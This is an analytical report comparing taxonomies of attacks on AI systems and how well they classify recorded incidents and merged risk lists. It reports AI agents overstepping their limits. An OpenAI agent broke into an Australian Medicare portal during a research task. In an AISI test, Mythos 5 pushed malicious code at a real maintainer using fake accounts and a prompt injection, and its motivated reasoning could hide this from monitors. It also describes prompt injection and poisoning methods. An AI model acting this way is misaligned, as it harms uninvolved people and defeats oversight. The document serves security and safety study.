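The 2026 edition of OWASP's LLM list has its own mappings, which OWASP says cover NIST and ATLAS, among others. According to Cyber Security News, the NIST documents in the appendix are the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, its companion for generative AI. The attack taxonomy is not included, so an auditor with a NISTAML identifier would still have to find the matching OWASP entry themselves.

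In *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026) compared schemes using cases instead of names. They checked 52 ATLAS case studies against OWASP's top ten and found substantial but uneven alignment. Some OWASP categories rarely appeared in the cases, some vulnerabilities depended on the type of data, and OWASP's list did not cover the attackers' preparations.

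The gap in preparations is expected, because OWASP lists risks to an application, and an attacker who reads a company's research papers has not yet touched the application. The rarity of some categories is harder to interpret. ATLAS collects attacks, while OWASP's list includes harms that need no attacker, such as misinformation, so rarity may be a poor guide to how often those harms occur.

Two schemes may both have an entry called "prompt injection" but differ on half the cases that belong in it. Comparing cases takes more work than matching names, but it finds differences that matching names would miss.

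### Would two people choose the same label?

Even a perfect crosswalk would be of limited use if people applied the original labels differently. Krawczyk and colleagues found a related problem in the AI Incident Database. The database lets people classify incidents with several taxonomies, but these fields are optional and people fill them in inconsistently. Most reports contain only basic facts such as the title, date and organisation involved.

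That finding concerns whether people use the labels at all. Measuring agreement would require at least two people to classify the same attacks separately. Researchers often report the result as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two analysts label 100 attacks as either prompt injection or jailbreak and agree on 80. If each uses "prompt injection" for 70 of them, chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Much of the 80% agreement could come from both analysts favouring the more common label.

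Such a test would show whether a scheme meets Howard and Longstaff's requirement that categories be unambiguous, and where its definitions need work. If most disagreements concerned direct prompts to models that have no designer's instructions, for instance, one clarifying sentence might resolve them.

Krawczyk and colleagues describe how people using a taxonomy of goals, methods and failures with the AI Incident Database can record how confident they are in a label and quote the text that supports it. This practice could help in the meantime, because someone who disagrees with a label can see whether the dispute is about the facts or the definition.

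### Work on shared terms

Vassilev and colleagues note that different communities use different terms, and they wrote the NIST taxonomy partly to create a standard terminology that unifies earlier work. Kiribuchi and colleagues found the result too complex for many practitioners and produced a simpler classification. Both are useful, but the simpler one gives newcomers another set of terms to learn.

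Formal standards may have a better chance of settling the terms, because buyers and regulators can require people to follow them. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a guide separate from the top ten lists, says it helped shape ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act. The European draft is presumably prEN 18282, due in January 2027. In 2022, ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published an ontology of AI threats that defines the main concepts and how they relate.

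Shared contributors could bring the vocabularies closer together, since they have a reason to use the same words in a guide and a standard. But OWASP's influence on a standard does not mean the standard will follow the OWASP top ten, which can be reordered with every edition. NIST's November 2026 draft replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence", so anyone who maintains an existing crosswalk will have to check whether the new attack entries still mean the same things as the old ones.

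## How the schemes cope with recorded incidents

Even if the schemes all used the same terms, their classes of attack might not match the attacks that organisations face. The NIST taxonomy is based on published research, and ATLAS accepts techniques that have worked only in a laboratory. Both can be checked against records of real incidents, although these are also incomplete.

### What ENISA counts

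ENISA's 2020 and 2021 reports on AI list things that could go wrong. Its annual Threat Landscape instead sorts cybersecurity incidents of all kinds that have happened. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) analyses 4,875 incidents from 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025. Most came from open sources, and EU governments and partner organisations also shared anonymised information. ENISA does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December.

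| Breakdown | Main categories |
|---|---|
| Type of incident | Distributed denial of service (DDoS) 76.7%, intrusion 17.8% |
| Way in | Phishing about 60%, software flaws 21.3%, botnets 9.9%, malicious applications 8%, insiders 0.8% |
| Threat category | Mobile 42.4%, web 27.3%, industrial systems 18.2%, supply chain 10.6% |

A DDoS attack floods a website with traffic from many computers. Political activists carried out most of the DDoS attacks in the dataset, usually with very little effect, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of harm.

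The rows of the table can't be combined either. A flood of traffic to a government website is not a mobile threat, so mobile threats can't make up 42.4% of a set in which 76.7% of incidents are DDoS attacks. The threat categories must describe a smaller group, but Boutemeur and colleagues do not give its size, so readers can't work out how many supply chain incidents the 10.6% share represents.

None of these breakdowns has a category for attacks on AI. A poisoned model would presumably count as a supply chain threat and a hijacked email assistant as an intrusion, so a reader could not pick out either in the totals.

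Boutemeur and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A DDoS attack is visible at once, and the attackers often claim it, whereas reports of cyberespionage typically appear between six months and more than four years later. ENISA stopped collecting data on the last day of the period, so espionage from the first half of 2025 is probably mostly missing. An increase in reports may also reflect readers' interest rather than more attacks. Both problems probably affect records of attacks on AI, since a backdoor can stay hidden until someone uses the trigger, and AI gets a lot of attention.

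### AI as a tool, a lure and a target

In the 2025 edition, AI appears mainly as a tool for attackers. Criminals use language models to write phishing emails and malware, and they use fake voices and video for fraud. Groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea have used commercial chatbots, mostly for research. Attackers also lure people to fake websites for popular AI tools, such as DeepSeek, and install malware on their computers.

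Boutemeur and colleagues write in their section on AI that over 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI to some extent. They cite KnowBe4, a company that sells anti-phishing training. Their summary makes a much broader claim, that AI-supported phishing made up more than 80% of all observed "social engineering activity worldwide".

Using AI as a tool can also involve attacking a model. When a criminal jailbreaks a commercial chatbot to write malware, NIST calls it misuse enablement. But Boutemeur and colleagues see signs that criminals are moving from jailbreaks to customised systems on their own servers, and NIST's definition does not cover a model that never had any restrictions.

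Boutemeur and colleagues conclude from public evidence that people misuse AI tools more often than they try to compromise AI systems. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* (2026), from the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, also emphasises attackers who use AI. The targets in ENISA's edition include models on hosting sites, coding assistants and flawed AI software. Some of these examples are researchers' demonstrations rather than criminal attacks.

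Boutemeur and colleagues mention neither membership inference nor model extraction in their section on AI. This is only weak evidence that nobody carries out these attacks, because they can go undetected. Someone who queries the HIV clinic's model, for example, leaves only a log of ordinary-looking queries, so the clinic may never learn what he inferred.

In its July 2026 paper on the most advanced models, ENISA gives more attention to AI systems as a way for attackers to get in. It warns of "inside-out" attacks, in which an attacker enters through a trusted software update or a compromised open-source component, without breaking through the outer defences. It also describes agents that run on staff computers and in browsers as "critical new attack surfaces". It does not count incidents of either kind.

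The paper also gives a reason to distrust future counts. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their scheme for reporting flaws because they could not handle the volume of reports, many of them poor and written with AI. The companies ENISA spoke to say the quality has since improved, but the number of confirmed flaws now depends partly on how many reports people have time to check.

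### Cheap methods

Specialists were already worried about the gap between research and practice before ChatGPT. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that researchers had concentrated on methods that few attackers use. (Hyrum Anderson later helped write the NIST taxonomy.) A gradient measures how a model's output responds to small changes in its input, so an attacker can use it to calculate the most effective alteration. Computing a gradient requires detailed knowledge of the model or a good substitute model.

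Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. A keyword search is a crude test, since a journalist might describe evasion without using the word.

NIST cites a set of 100 phishing pages as a real case of evasion. Researchers had collected possible attempts to fool a commercial detector, stopping when they reached 100. In 25 of the pages the attackers had changed how the company's name looked, in 23 they had blurred the logo, and in 16 they had left out the name. Some pages used several tricks.

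Vassilev and colleagues call all 100 pages "adversarial examples", but Apruzzese and colleagues write that it is extremely difficult to prove whether a page came from a gradient method or an educated guess. Their sample includes only pages about which the detector was unsure, so it excludes any attack that made the detector confident that a page was harmless.

Facebook's defence against spam shows why calculated attacks are hard to carry out. It has four layers that check for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and, finally, forbidden content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer stopped him, and the same post may get different responses at different times. An attacker with what NIST calls "query access" sees the model's outputs, but this spammer sees only what happened to his post.

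Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest, teams had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them. Four teams succeeded with every page. The winning team of two used 320 queries but finished on the last of 42 days, partly because they had waited to see how others were doing. One person working alone used 608 queries but finished in 12 days, which a criminal would probably prefer.

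Apruzzese and colleagues argue on economic grounds that attackers have no reason to pay for a sophisticated method while a cheap one works, and that defenders deal first with the attacks they see most. Researchers had other priorities. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% used image data, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

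A system tested against the strongest attacker can be expected to withstand weaker ones only if they use milder versions of the same method. A detector trained to resist tiny calculated changes to a logo, for example, may still fail when a phisher removes the logo. This research is usually defended on the broader claim that such a system should withstand weaker attackers in general.

Later studies mostly support the economic argument but don't measure how often attacks happen. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) deals with systems that watch networks for intruders. Outsiders normally can't see such a model's gradients or send it test queries, so simple changes made without feedback from the model are more practical than gradient-based attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to attack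 a deployed detector, but acknowledges that a real attacker might try random changes and keep the best ones. Shifat and colleagues still provide the closest thing to a count, having found mostly familiar software weaknesses in their 100 advisories.

Even if the economic argument is right, attackers may not always use simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who wrote that the expensive part of an adversarial attack is "the engineering part of building a tool", not the calculation. AI now writes a lot of software, and ENISA expects it to keep lowering the cost of finding flaws, so an attack that was too much trouble in 2022 may be practical today.

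### Malicious models and packages

The AI supply chain attacks that ENISA describes are the easiest to classify. According to Boutemeur and colleagues, attackers reportedly distributed packages containing malware through poisoned models on hosting sites and through PyPI, the main public collection of Python software.

ENISA's 2021 list (compromise of components), ATLAS and OWASP each have an entry that fits this incident. Whether NIST has one depends on what was wrong with the file. Its 2025 edition has an identifier, .051, for a model whose parameters someone altered, but none for a file that runs harmful code when a program loads it. Harmful code seems more likely here because the attackers used these models to spread malware, although the word "poisoned" suggests altered parameters.

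Another ENISA example, the "Rules File Backdoor", has an even more misleading name. The attacker puts malicious instructions in a configuration file that coding assistants such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot read. This is indirect prompt injection (.015) through the supply chain, not a backdoor in NIST's sense, because the model is unchanged. An analyst misled by the name might inspect the model instead of deleting the file.

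These cases fit the schemes because in each, a person attacked an AI system or the people who build one. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 are different.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending for OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

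OpenAI told the agency by email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or kept a way back in. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's statement that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

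NIST's taxonomy has no class for this incident. The target was an ordinary web server, and NIST leaves out both conventional break-ins and failures without an adversary. The roles ENISA's Threat Landscape gives AI don't fit well either. AI was neither the target nor a lure, and calling it a tool implies that somebody used it to break in, but its task was to do research.

An analyst could describe the break-in itself with techniques that ATLAS shares with ATT&CK, such as exploiting a public-facing application. That description would be accurate and useful to Services Australia, but it would leave out what made the incident unusual, because it would be the same if a human hacker had done it.

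OWASP's lists come closest, because "excessive agency" covers damaging actions whatever their cause, and the list for agents includes "rogue agents". But the standard remedy is only partly suitable. An agent that researches public spending needs to visit government websites, so its owner can't remove that access. The owner could restrict what the agent may send to those sites, though this might also stop it from using some ordinary search forms.

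The incident also shows how long such events can go unrecorded. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, after 83 days. Anyone who compiled a list of incidents at the end of August would have missed it.

### The AISI test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models could help people carry out cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately makes the test conditions permissive, giving models access to the open internet and disabling some safety filters. From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during 122 attempts at two challenges, according to AISI's technical report, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

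The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's own study, describes how the model tried to solve its challenge by getting malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve the code, and it wrote a prompt injection to mislead other AI coding assistants. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reports that nobody was harmed.

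NIST's dimensions can describe one part of this incident, the prompt injection, which was indirect (.015), relied on resource control and aimed at an integrity violation in somebody else's assistant. NIST gives no identifier to the malicious code or the fake accounts because they are conventional methods. ATLAS can record the whole sequence if its "adversary" may be a model. The case would still be hard to file by type, because it began as an authorised exercise and became an incident when the model acted against people outside the exercise.

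The harder problem is intent, which separates an attack from an accident. AISI's staff did not mean to attack anyone. The model planned the attack in some detail, but its output often described the maintainer as simulated, which might make the act a mistake.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested that explanation. The model was continuing its task from a summary of earlier work, and they added to that summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model carry on with simulated tools or asked it about the situation. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

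The model's answers and its actions therefore point to different classes. Its answers identified the act as harmful, which suggests a deliberate attack. But its reasoning during the task often either concluded on poor grounds that the target was simulated or didn't consider harm at all. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". A taxonomy based on intent has no rule for choosing between the two classes, and "intent" may not apply to a model as it does to a spammer.

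Mythos 5's behaviour was common. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The gap between their answers and their actions was smaller when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, and just three models showed it clearly on that question.

The table shows how the main schemes would classify the three kinds of incident.

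| | Malicious model or package | Medicare portal | AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | .051 if the parameters are poisoned, otherwise none | None | .015 for the prompt injection, none for the rest |
| ENISA 2021 | Compromise of components | Failure or malfunction, at a stretch | Compromise of components for the project, nothing clear for the model's conduct |
| ATLAS | Supply chain compromise | Conventional techniques only | Several techniques, if a model can be the adversary |
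| OWASP | Supply chain | Excessive agency, rogue agents | Excessive agency, rogue agents, prompt injection |

### Is it a matter for safety instead?

There is a good case that NIST's taxonomy is not at fault here, because conduct of this kind belongs in a classification of safety failures. The developer of a misbehaving model has to find out why training did not prevent the conduct, and a list of attack classes does not help with that. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe because the model had used fake identities to submit malicious code. That is a judgement about the model's character, and NISTAML has no number for it and probably shouldn't.

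Records of such failures already exist. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists the AISI test as a single incident involving both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. ENISA's 2020 list shows the problems that can arise when one scheme tries to cover everything.

But the reply covers only the developer's side of the incident. The maintainer of the software project received malicious code and pressure from fake accounts, and needed the same defences as against a criminal. Services Australia had to confirm and repair a flaw in its server regardless of who found it. A safety record that mentions only "unsanctioned actions" would help neither of them prepare for the next attempt.

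An investigator may also not know at first what kind of case it is. Suppose a company finds that an agent has broken into its server. A criminal may have told the agent to do it, or a hidden instruction on a web page may have hijacked it. The agent may have gone beyond a harmless task, as in the Medicare case. Or its operator may have made a mistake. Anthropic describes four other incidents in which it told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Anyone who assigned the case to a safety team or a security team on the first day would have to guess the cause.

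The causes can also combine. Out-Law, a legal news service, lists some of the factors that AISI thought might have contributed to its incident: AISI had disabled some cybersecurity safeguards, deliberately given the agents internet access, and not told them explicitly what they must not do online. AISI could have changed these decisions without knowing anything about the model's motives. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise call it essential to build test environments in which a model can't cause harm even if it tries.

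The reply therefore identifies the cause correctly but misclassifies the event. Two linked records would be better, one classifying the attack for the people it targeted and one classifying the failure for those who built or ran the agent. Both should state who or what acted, on whose instructions, and whether the target was an AI system. NIST's five dimensions don't directly cover any of these facts, because researchers developed them when every attacker was a person and every target was a model.

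Neither kind of record is likely to be complete. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that motivated reasoning can hide misconduct from the systems developers use to monitor their models. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

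## Lists compiled from mixed sources

No single scheme has a clear place for everything from a poisoned model to an agent that breaks into a government website, so organisations often merge several schemes into one list. A hospital with a diagnostic model and a chatbot, for example, might want one spreadsheet of everything that could go wrong, with a column naming who is responsible for each.

For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 74 classifications of AI risk and sorted their contents into 24 subdomains. The average classification covered eight subdomains and the broadest covered 20, so a single source can miss most of them. Slattery and colleagues also warn that people use one word for different risks. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to a government spying on its citizens.

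Merging can help with both problems, but only if the compiler reads the definitions. Pasting the entries together and deleting identical names will leave duplicates of attacks that the sources name differently, and will lose attacks that share a name with a different attack.

### Merging 23 entries on poisoning

Poisoning is a good test because the word appears in all four main schemes. The example below starts with 23 entries: the 15 lines on poisoning and backdoors in the NIST index by Vassilev and colleagues, two entries from ENISA's 2021 list, two from OWASP's current lists, and four from ATLAS about material that a trained model takes as input. It omits ATLAS's techniques for poisoning training data and models, which would probably match NIST's entries.

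Anyone compiling a list from mixed sources needs a rule for deciding when two entries are the same. Here, two entries describe the same mechanism if the attacker alters the same thing in both. Separate columns record the effect on the model, the attacker's route and the type of AI system.

| Step | Decision | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Copy every entry | 23 |
| 1 | Count each NIST identifier once | 16 |
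| 2 | Merge NIST's three identifiers for model poisoning (.011, .026 and .051) | 14 |
| 3 | Set aside four broad headings: ENISA's "poisoning", OWASP's "data and model poisoning" and "memory and context poisoning", and ATLAS's "AI Agent Context Poisoning" | 10 |
| 4 | Merge six kinds of tampering with training data: NIST's .012, .013, .021, .023 and .024, and ENISA's "label modification" | 5 |

The first step is clerical. Backdoor poisoning (.023), for instance, appears three times in the index because it is listed under two goals and two types of system. The second step follows from the rule, since the attacker changes the model's parameters in all three cases.

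The third step is riskier, because a compiler can safely set aside a heading only if other entries cover everything under it. OWASP's "data and model poisoning" also includes using fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals, which none of the other 22 entries cover. The compiler could reasonably leave this out as misuse of one's own copy of a model, but should record the decision so that readers know why the attack is missing.

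The fourth step loses the most information. It puts an attack that ruins a spam filter for everyone in the same row as one that blocks a single email. Barreno and colleagues tested a defence that caught the first kind but mostly missed the second. The effects column therefore has to record whether the poisoning lowers general performance, changes a few chosen answers or plants a trigger.

| What the attacker alters | Entries merged | What the other columns must keep |
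|---|---|---|
| Training data | NIST .012, .013, .021, .023 and .024; ENISA label modification | The effect, and whether the attacker controls the labels |
| The model's parameters | NIST .011, .026 and .051 | The effect, and whether a supplier delivered the model |
| A database that the model searches | ATLAS RAG Poisoning | Who can add documents |
| An agent's long-term memory | ATLAS sub-technique for memory | Which later tasks used the planted text |
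| A single conversation | ATLAS sub-technique for conversations | Which actions the agent took before it ended |

The total depends on the compiler's rule. Separating the three effects for training data and parameters as well would give nine mechanisms. Under NIST's glossary, which limits poisoning to interference during training, only the first two rows would remain and the other three would move to prompt injection. All of these totals are defensible, so compilers who report a total should also state their rule.

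Even a careful search can miss an entry. Someone compiling a list who searched entry names only for "poisoning" and "backdoor" would miss NIST's .037, "training data attacks", although NIST uses that identifier beside a passage on poisoning.

### Repeats, mixed units and lost definitions

Larger compilations, including two from late 2025, have the same problems on a bigger scale. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) merges technical and legal risks so that companies can estimate their financial losses. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) combines attacks on AI with harmful content.

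Huwyler lists some attacks twice under different names. "Tainted Open-Source Models" appears under poisoning and "Compromised Pre-trained Model" under supply chain, but a downloaded model with a backdoor fits both entries. He also lists extraction attacks under "Adversarial" and model extraction under "IP Threat".

Datasets of attacks repeat each other too. The security company HiddenLayer reviewed 11 datasets of prompt injections and recommended only four, according to a summary by Krawczyk and colleagues. One of the rejected datasets, HackAPrompt, has 602,000 samples and no labels. Another is a repackaged version of HackAPrompt, so anyone who combined the two would count many prompts twice.

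Other lists, like OWASP's top ten, mix different kinds of entries. Huwyler's "sub-threats" include membership inference (an attack), a vulnerable software framework (a weakness), factual hallucination (a failure) and "Shadow AI Usage" (roughly, employees using AI without approval). Chang and colleagues count 112 "subtechniques", but 25 of them are categories of harmful content, such as profanity and animal abuse, which are outputs a tester might try to get from a chatbot rather than techniques for getting them.

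Definitions can get lost when someone compiling a list copies only the names. Huwyler describes his sub-threats as "operationally defined", but his paper lists most of them by name alone. "Logic Corruption" could mean changing a program's code or teaching a model a false rule, and the two require different repairs.

A heading can also change what an entry seems to mean. Cisco's taxonomy, by Chang and colleagues, lists "knowledge base poisoning" under training data poisoning, whereas NIST puts it under indirect prompt injection. A team that relied on Cisco's heading might retrain the model when it only needed to delete the planted document.

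### Old editions under new names

A compiler can also attach the wrong date to a source. A public GitHub index of papers on language model security lists NIST's 2025 taxonomy with the correct title and link, but dates it January 2024 and names only Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce and Anderson. NIST's own citation gives the year as 2025 and also names Xander Davies and Maia Hamin.

The date and the four names match NIST's record of the previous edition, so someone probably combined details from the two editions. According to the index, the entry was added manually in April 2026 and is labelled "reviewed". The entry also provides a citation with the wrong year, which readers can copy into their papers.

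The index's summary says the taxonomy covers "abuse" attacks, but the 2025 edition replaced that goal with the narrower "misuse". Someone who relied on the summary could put an attack under the wrong goal.

A title search would not reveal the mistake, because both editions have the same title. A 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues is also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, so a program that matched only the main title could merge all three documents.

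The OECD's AI Policy Navigator, an international collection of AI policies, has a better entry for the same NIST report. It gives the correct date and shows that a national contact added the entry on 6 May 2026 and an OECD analyst updated it 11 days later.

Category names also go out of date. Huwyler uses OWASP's old name "insecure output handling", as do Chang and colleagues, which suggests that neither list's terms were fully checked against the 2025 edition.

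### Laboratory results and misleading counts

A list that omits the sources of its attacks can make them look more common than they are. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study of "89 real-world ML attack scenarios". The number and the sources match the 2022 study by Tidjon and Khomh, which included academic papers as well as incidents. Someone who read only the summary by Krawczyk and colleagues might think attackers had carried out all 89.

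Counting reports causes a similar problem, because the count mostly measures journalists' interest. In March 2026, the AI Incident Database had 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, or about four per incident, according to Krawczyk and colleagues. A dramatic failure of a famous chatbot might attract dozens of news stories, while a poisoned hospital model might attract one.

The same applies to counts of research papers and classifications. Slattery and colleagues found that 62% of the risks they classified arise after deployment and 13% before it. These figures show what authors write about, and the researchers acknowledge that judging the right balance would require evidence on how often risks occur and how severe they are. Yet they suggest that regulators could use training requirements for the 37% of risks attributed to humans and technical standards for the 42% attributed to AI. A regulator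 can't use these percentages to decide how much effort to devote to either, since one risk in the database might cause more harm than a hundred others.

Krawczyk and colleagues repeat a finding that cyberattacks affected "257 countries", although the United Nations has only 193 members. The original researchers may have counted territories or different spellings separately. A compiler who copied the figure without checking whether it was possible would repeat the mistake.

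### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Three compilations show how much methods can differ.

| | MIT AI Risk Repository | Cisco's framework | Huwyler's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,725 entries | 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques | Nine domains and 53 sub-threats |
| Sources | 74 documents from a systematic search and suggestions | Existing research, datasets, standards and products, with no published search method | 47 sources from a systematic search, plus regulations and standards |
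| Rule for including | Broad classifications of AI risk in English | None stated | A distinct form and documented evidence |
| Review | One person classified each entry and discussed it with the team where relevant | Cisco's own researchers | No second reader mentioned |
| Updating | Twice a year, with dated versions | Online, as threats emerge | Online, with no stated schedule |

The repository by Slattery and colleagues has the clearest method. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The March 2026 version has 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

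That total counts some risks more than once. Slattery and colleagues recorded both broad categories, such as "privacy risks", and narrower ones within them. Their sources also include three related taxonomies by the same lead author and two editions of an international report on AI safety. Keeping each source's wording makes the database useful for comparing authors, but anyone counting distinct risks would first have to merge entries, as in the poisoning example.

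The 74 documents do not include NIST's attack taxonomy, ENISA's reports, ATLAS or OWASP's lists. Slattery and colleagues excluded classifications that cover only one category of risk, which would rule out most lists of attacks. Evasion, poisoning and jailbreaks all fall into the same one of their 24 subdomains, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks". The hospital could use the repository to check whether it had overlooked discrimination or overreliance on its chatbot, but would need another source to plan its security tests.

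The repository helps with a problem that NIST's dimensions leave unsolved. It records separately whether a human or an AI system causes a risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. "Intentional" means the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal. By that definition, Mythos 5 acted intentionally when it submitted malicious code during the AISI test, because doing so was part of its plan. An analyst could record this without deciding whether the model understood that its victim was real.

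One person classified each risk, and Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would choose the same categories. About 14% of the entries have no causal classification, mostly because the original sources contain too little information. The database has no ratings for likelihood or severity.

Each risk goes into one subdomain even if several apply. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) notes that MIT's incident data has the same restriction. The AISI test could count as a cyberattack or as an AI system pursuing its own goals. If it were filed under one, someone who looked only under the other would miss it.

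The researchers update the repository regularly. Between March and December 2025 they received 78 suggestions and accepted nine. They promise to label the website as an archive if they stop maintaining it.

### Cisco's framework

Cisco sells AI security products and has ties to one of the schemes its framework criticises. Fordyce and Anderson, two of the six people who wrote NIST's 2025 taxonomy, worked at Cisco when the taxonomy came out, according to NIST's publication page. Neither is a named author of Cisco's framework.

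The framework has four levels: the attacker's objective, the technique, the subtechnique and the exact procedure. Because procedures change too quickly, Chang and colleagues do not list them. Separate lists cover 22 threats to the supply chain and 14 to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools.

The most useful entries describe attacks between agents, which NIST's 2025 edition hardly covers. In "Trusted Agent Spoofing", an attacker impersonates an agent or service that other agents trust. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a malicious tool has the same name as a genuine database tool but a higher priority. Agents that ask for the database connect to the attacker's tool instead and may hand over private data. A designer can check for this by testing what happens when two tools have the same name.

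Cisco's report also gives some identifiers two meanings. AITech-1.3 is "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the main text but "Goal Manipulation" in the appendix, and the objective OB-005 is "System Manipulation" in one and "Persistence" in the other. A company that used these identifiers in its incident records would have to say which part of the report it had followed. The appendix also labels only 111 lines as subtechniques, one fewer than the stated total. Model inversion is labelled a technique but has a subtechnique's number, so Cisco may have counted it as both.

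Chang and colleagues compare their framework with four others on seven subjects, such as supply chains and content safety. They give Cisco a "Yes" on all seven, and NIST's taxonomy one "Yes" and six "Partial" ratings. They explain their criticisms in prose but publish no scoring rules, so another person could not repeat the comparison.

At least one rating looks wrong. ATLAS gets a "No" for systems with several agents or tools, although MITRE had added its first large set of agent techniques three months before Cisco's report. "Partial" would have been fairer. This doesn't make Cisco's own entries less useful, but it gives buyers a reason not to treat the comparison as an independent evaluation.

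### Huwyler's taxonomy and its 133 incidents

Huwyler links each of his nine domains to the kinds of loss it can cause, such as legal costs or damage to a company's reputation. A company could then estimate how often each event happens and what it costs, and use simulations to decide how much money to set aside. This is a reasonable use for a compiled list, and the security schemes mostly don't cover it.

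To validate the taxonomy, Huwyler classified 133 reports from the AI Incident Database, dated 30 May to 17 November 2025, and every one fit a category. Misuse accounted for 81 (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%) and supply chain problems for seven (5%).

That leaves nine incidents for the other six domains, which contain 36 sub-threats. Even if each incident matched a different sub-threat, 27 sub-threats would have no example. Poisoning alone has eight, so the sample provides almost no evidence about whether those eight are the right ones.

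The 100% result is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If 133 randomly chosen incidents all fit, up to about 2% of similar incidents could fail to fit (3/133, at the 95% confidence level). More importantly, incidents fit easily into very broad categories. "Misuse" includes prompt injection, which attacks a model, as well as deepfakes, which a criminal can make with a model that is working properly. Knowing that an incident fits that domain may therefore not help a security team decide what to protect. The result also doesn't show that a second person would choose the same domains.

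The paper describes its sample inconsistently. In the methods section, Huwyler dates the sample from 2019 to 2025 and names unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures. In the results, the sample covers less than six months, misuse is the most common failure and biases are rare. He suggests that companies seldom disclose biases, which is plausible but would not explain why the two sections disagree.

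Huwyler also claims better coverage than ATLAS, OWASP's LLM list and ENISA's threat reports, but his paper includes no table or count to support this. A fair test would classify the same 133 incidents with all four schemes. ATLAS would probably fail to classify many of the 36 unreliable outputs because it covers only attacks, whereas OWASP has a category for misinformation. His taxonomy may well cover more than any of the three, since it was designed to combine subjects they treat separately, but including hallucinations and biases doesn't necessarily make it better at classifying attacks.

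### Lists made by machines

People who compile these lists increasingly use software to find, extract and sort entries. Slattery and colleagues used ASReview, a program that learns from a person's decisions which documents are likely to be relevant and shows those first. They screened 7,945 of the 17,288 documents their search found and left the rest unread once no relevant ones seemed to remain.

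The researchers tested this with four important papers that they knew the program should find. It found three but ranked the fourth several thousand documents further down. They blamed a bug in the model, and after they switched to a different model, the missing paper appeared among the first two results. They might not have noticed the problem if they hadn't already known about the paper.

The database search missed 22 of the 43 documents in the first version, which the compilers found by following citations and asking experts.

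Automation doesn't remove mistakes already in a list. Foundjem and colleagues used AI agents to extract threats, but their list of attacks missing from ATLAS still included the cryptocurrency theft from the 2022 study. To catch such mistakes, someone has to check whether each entry is an attack on AI.

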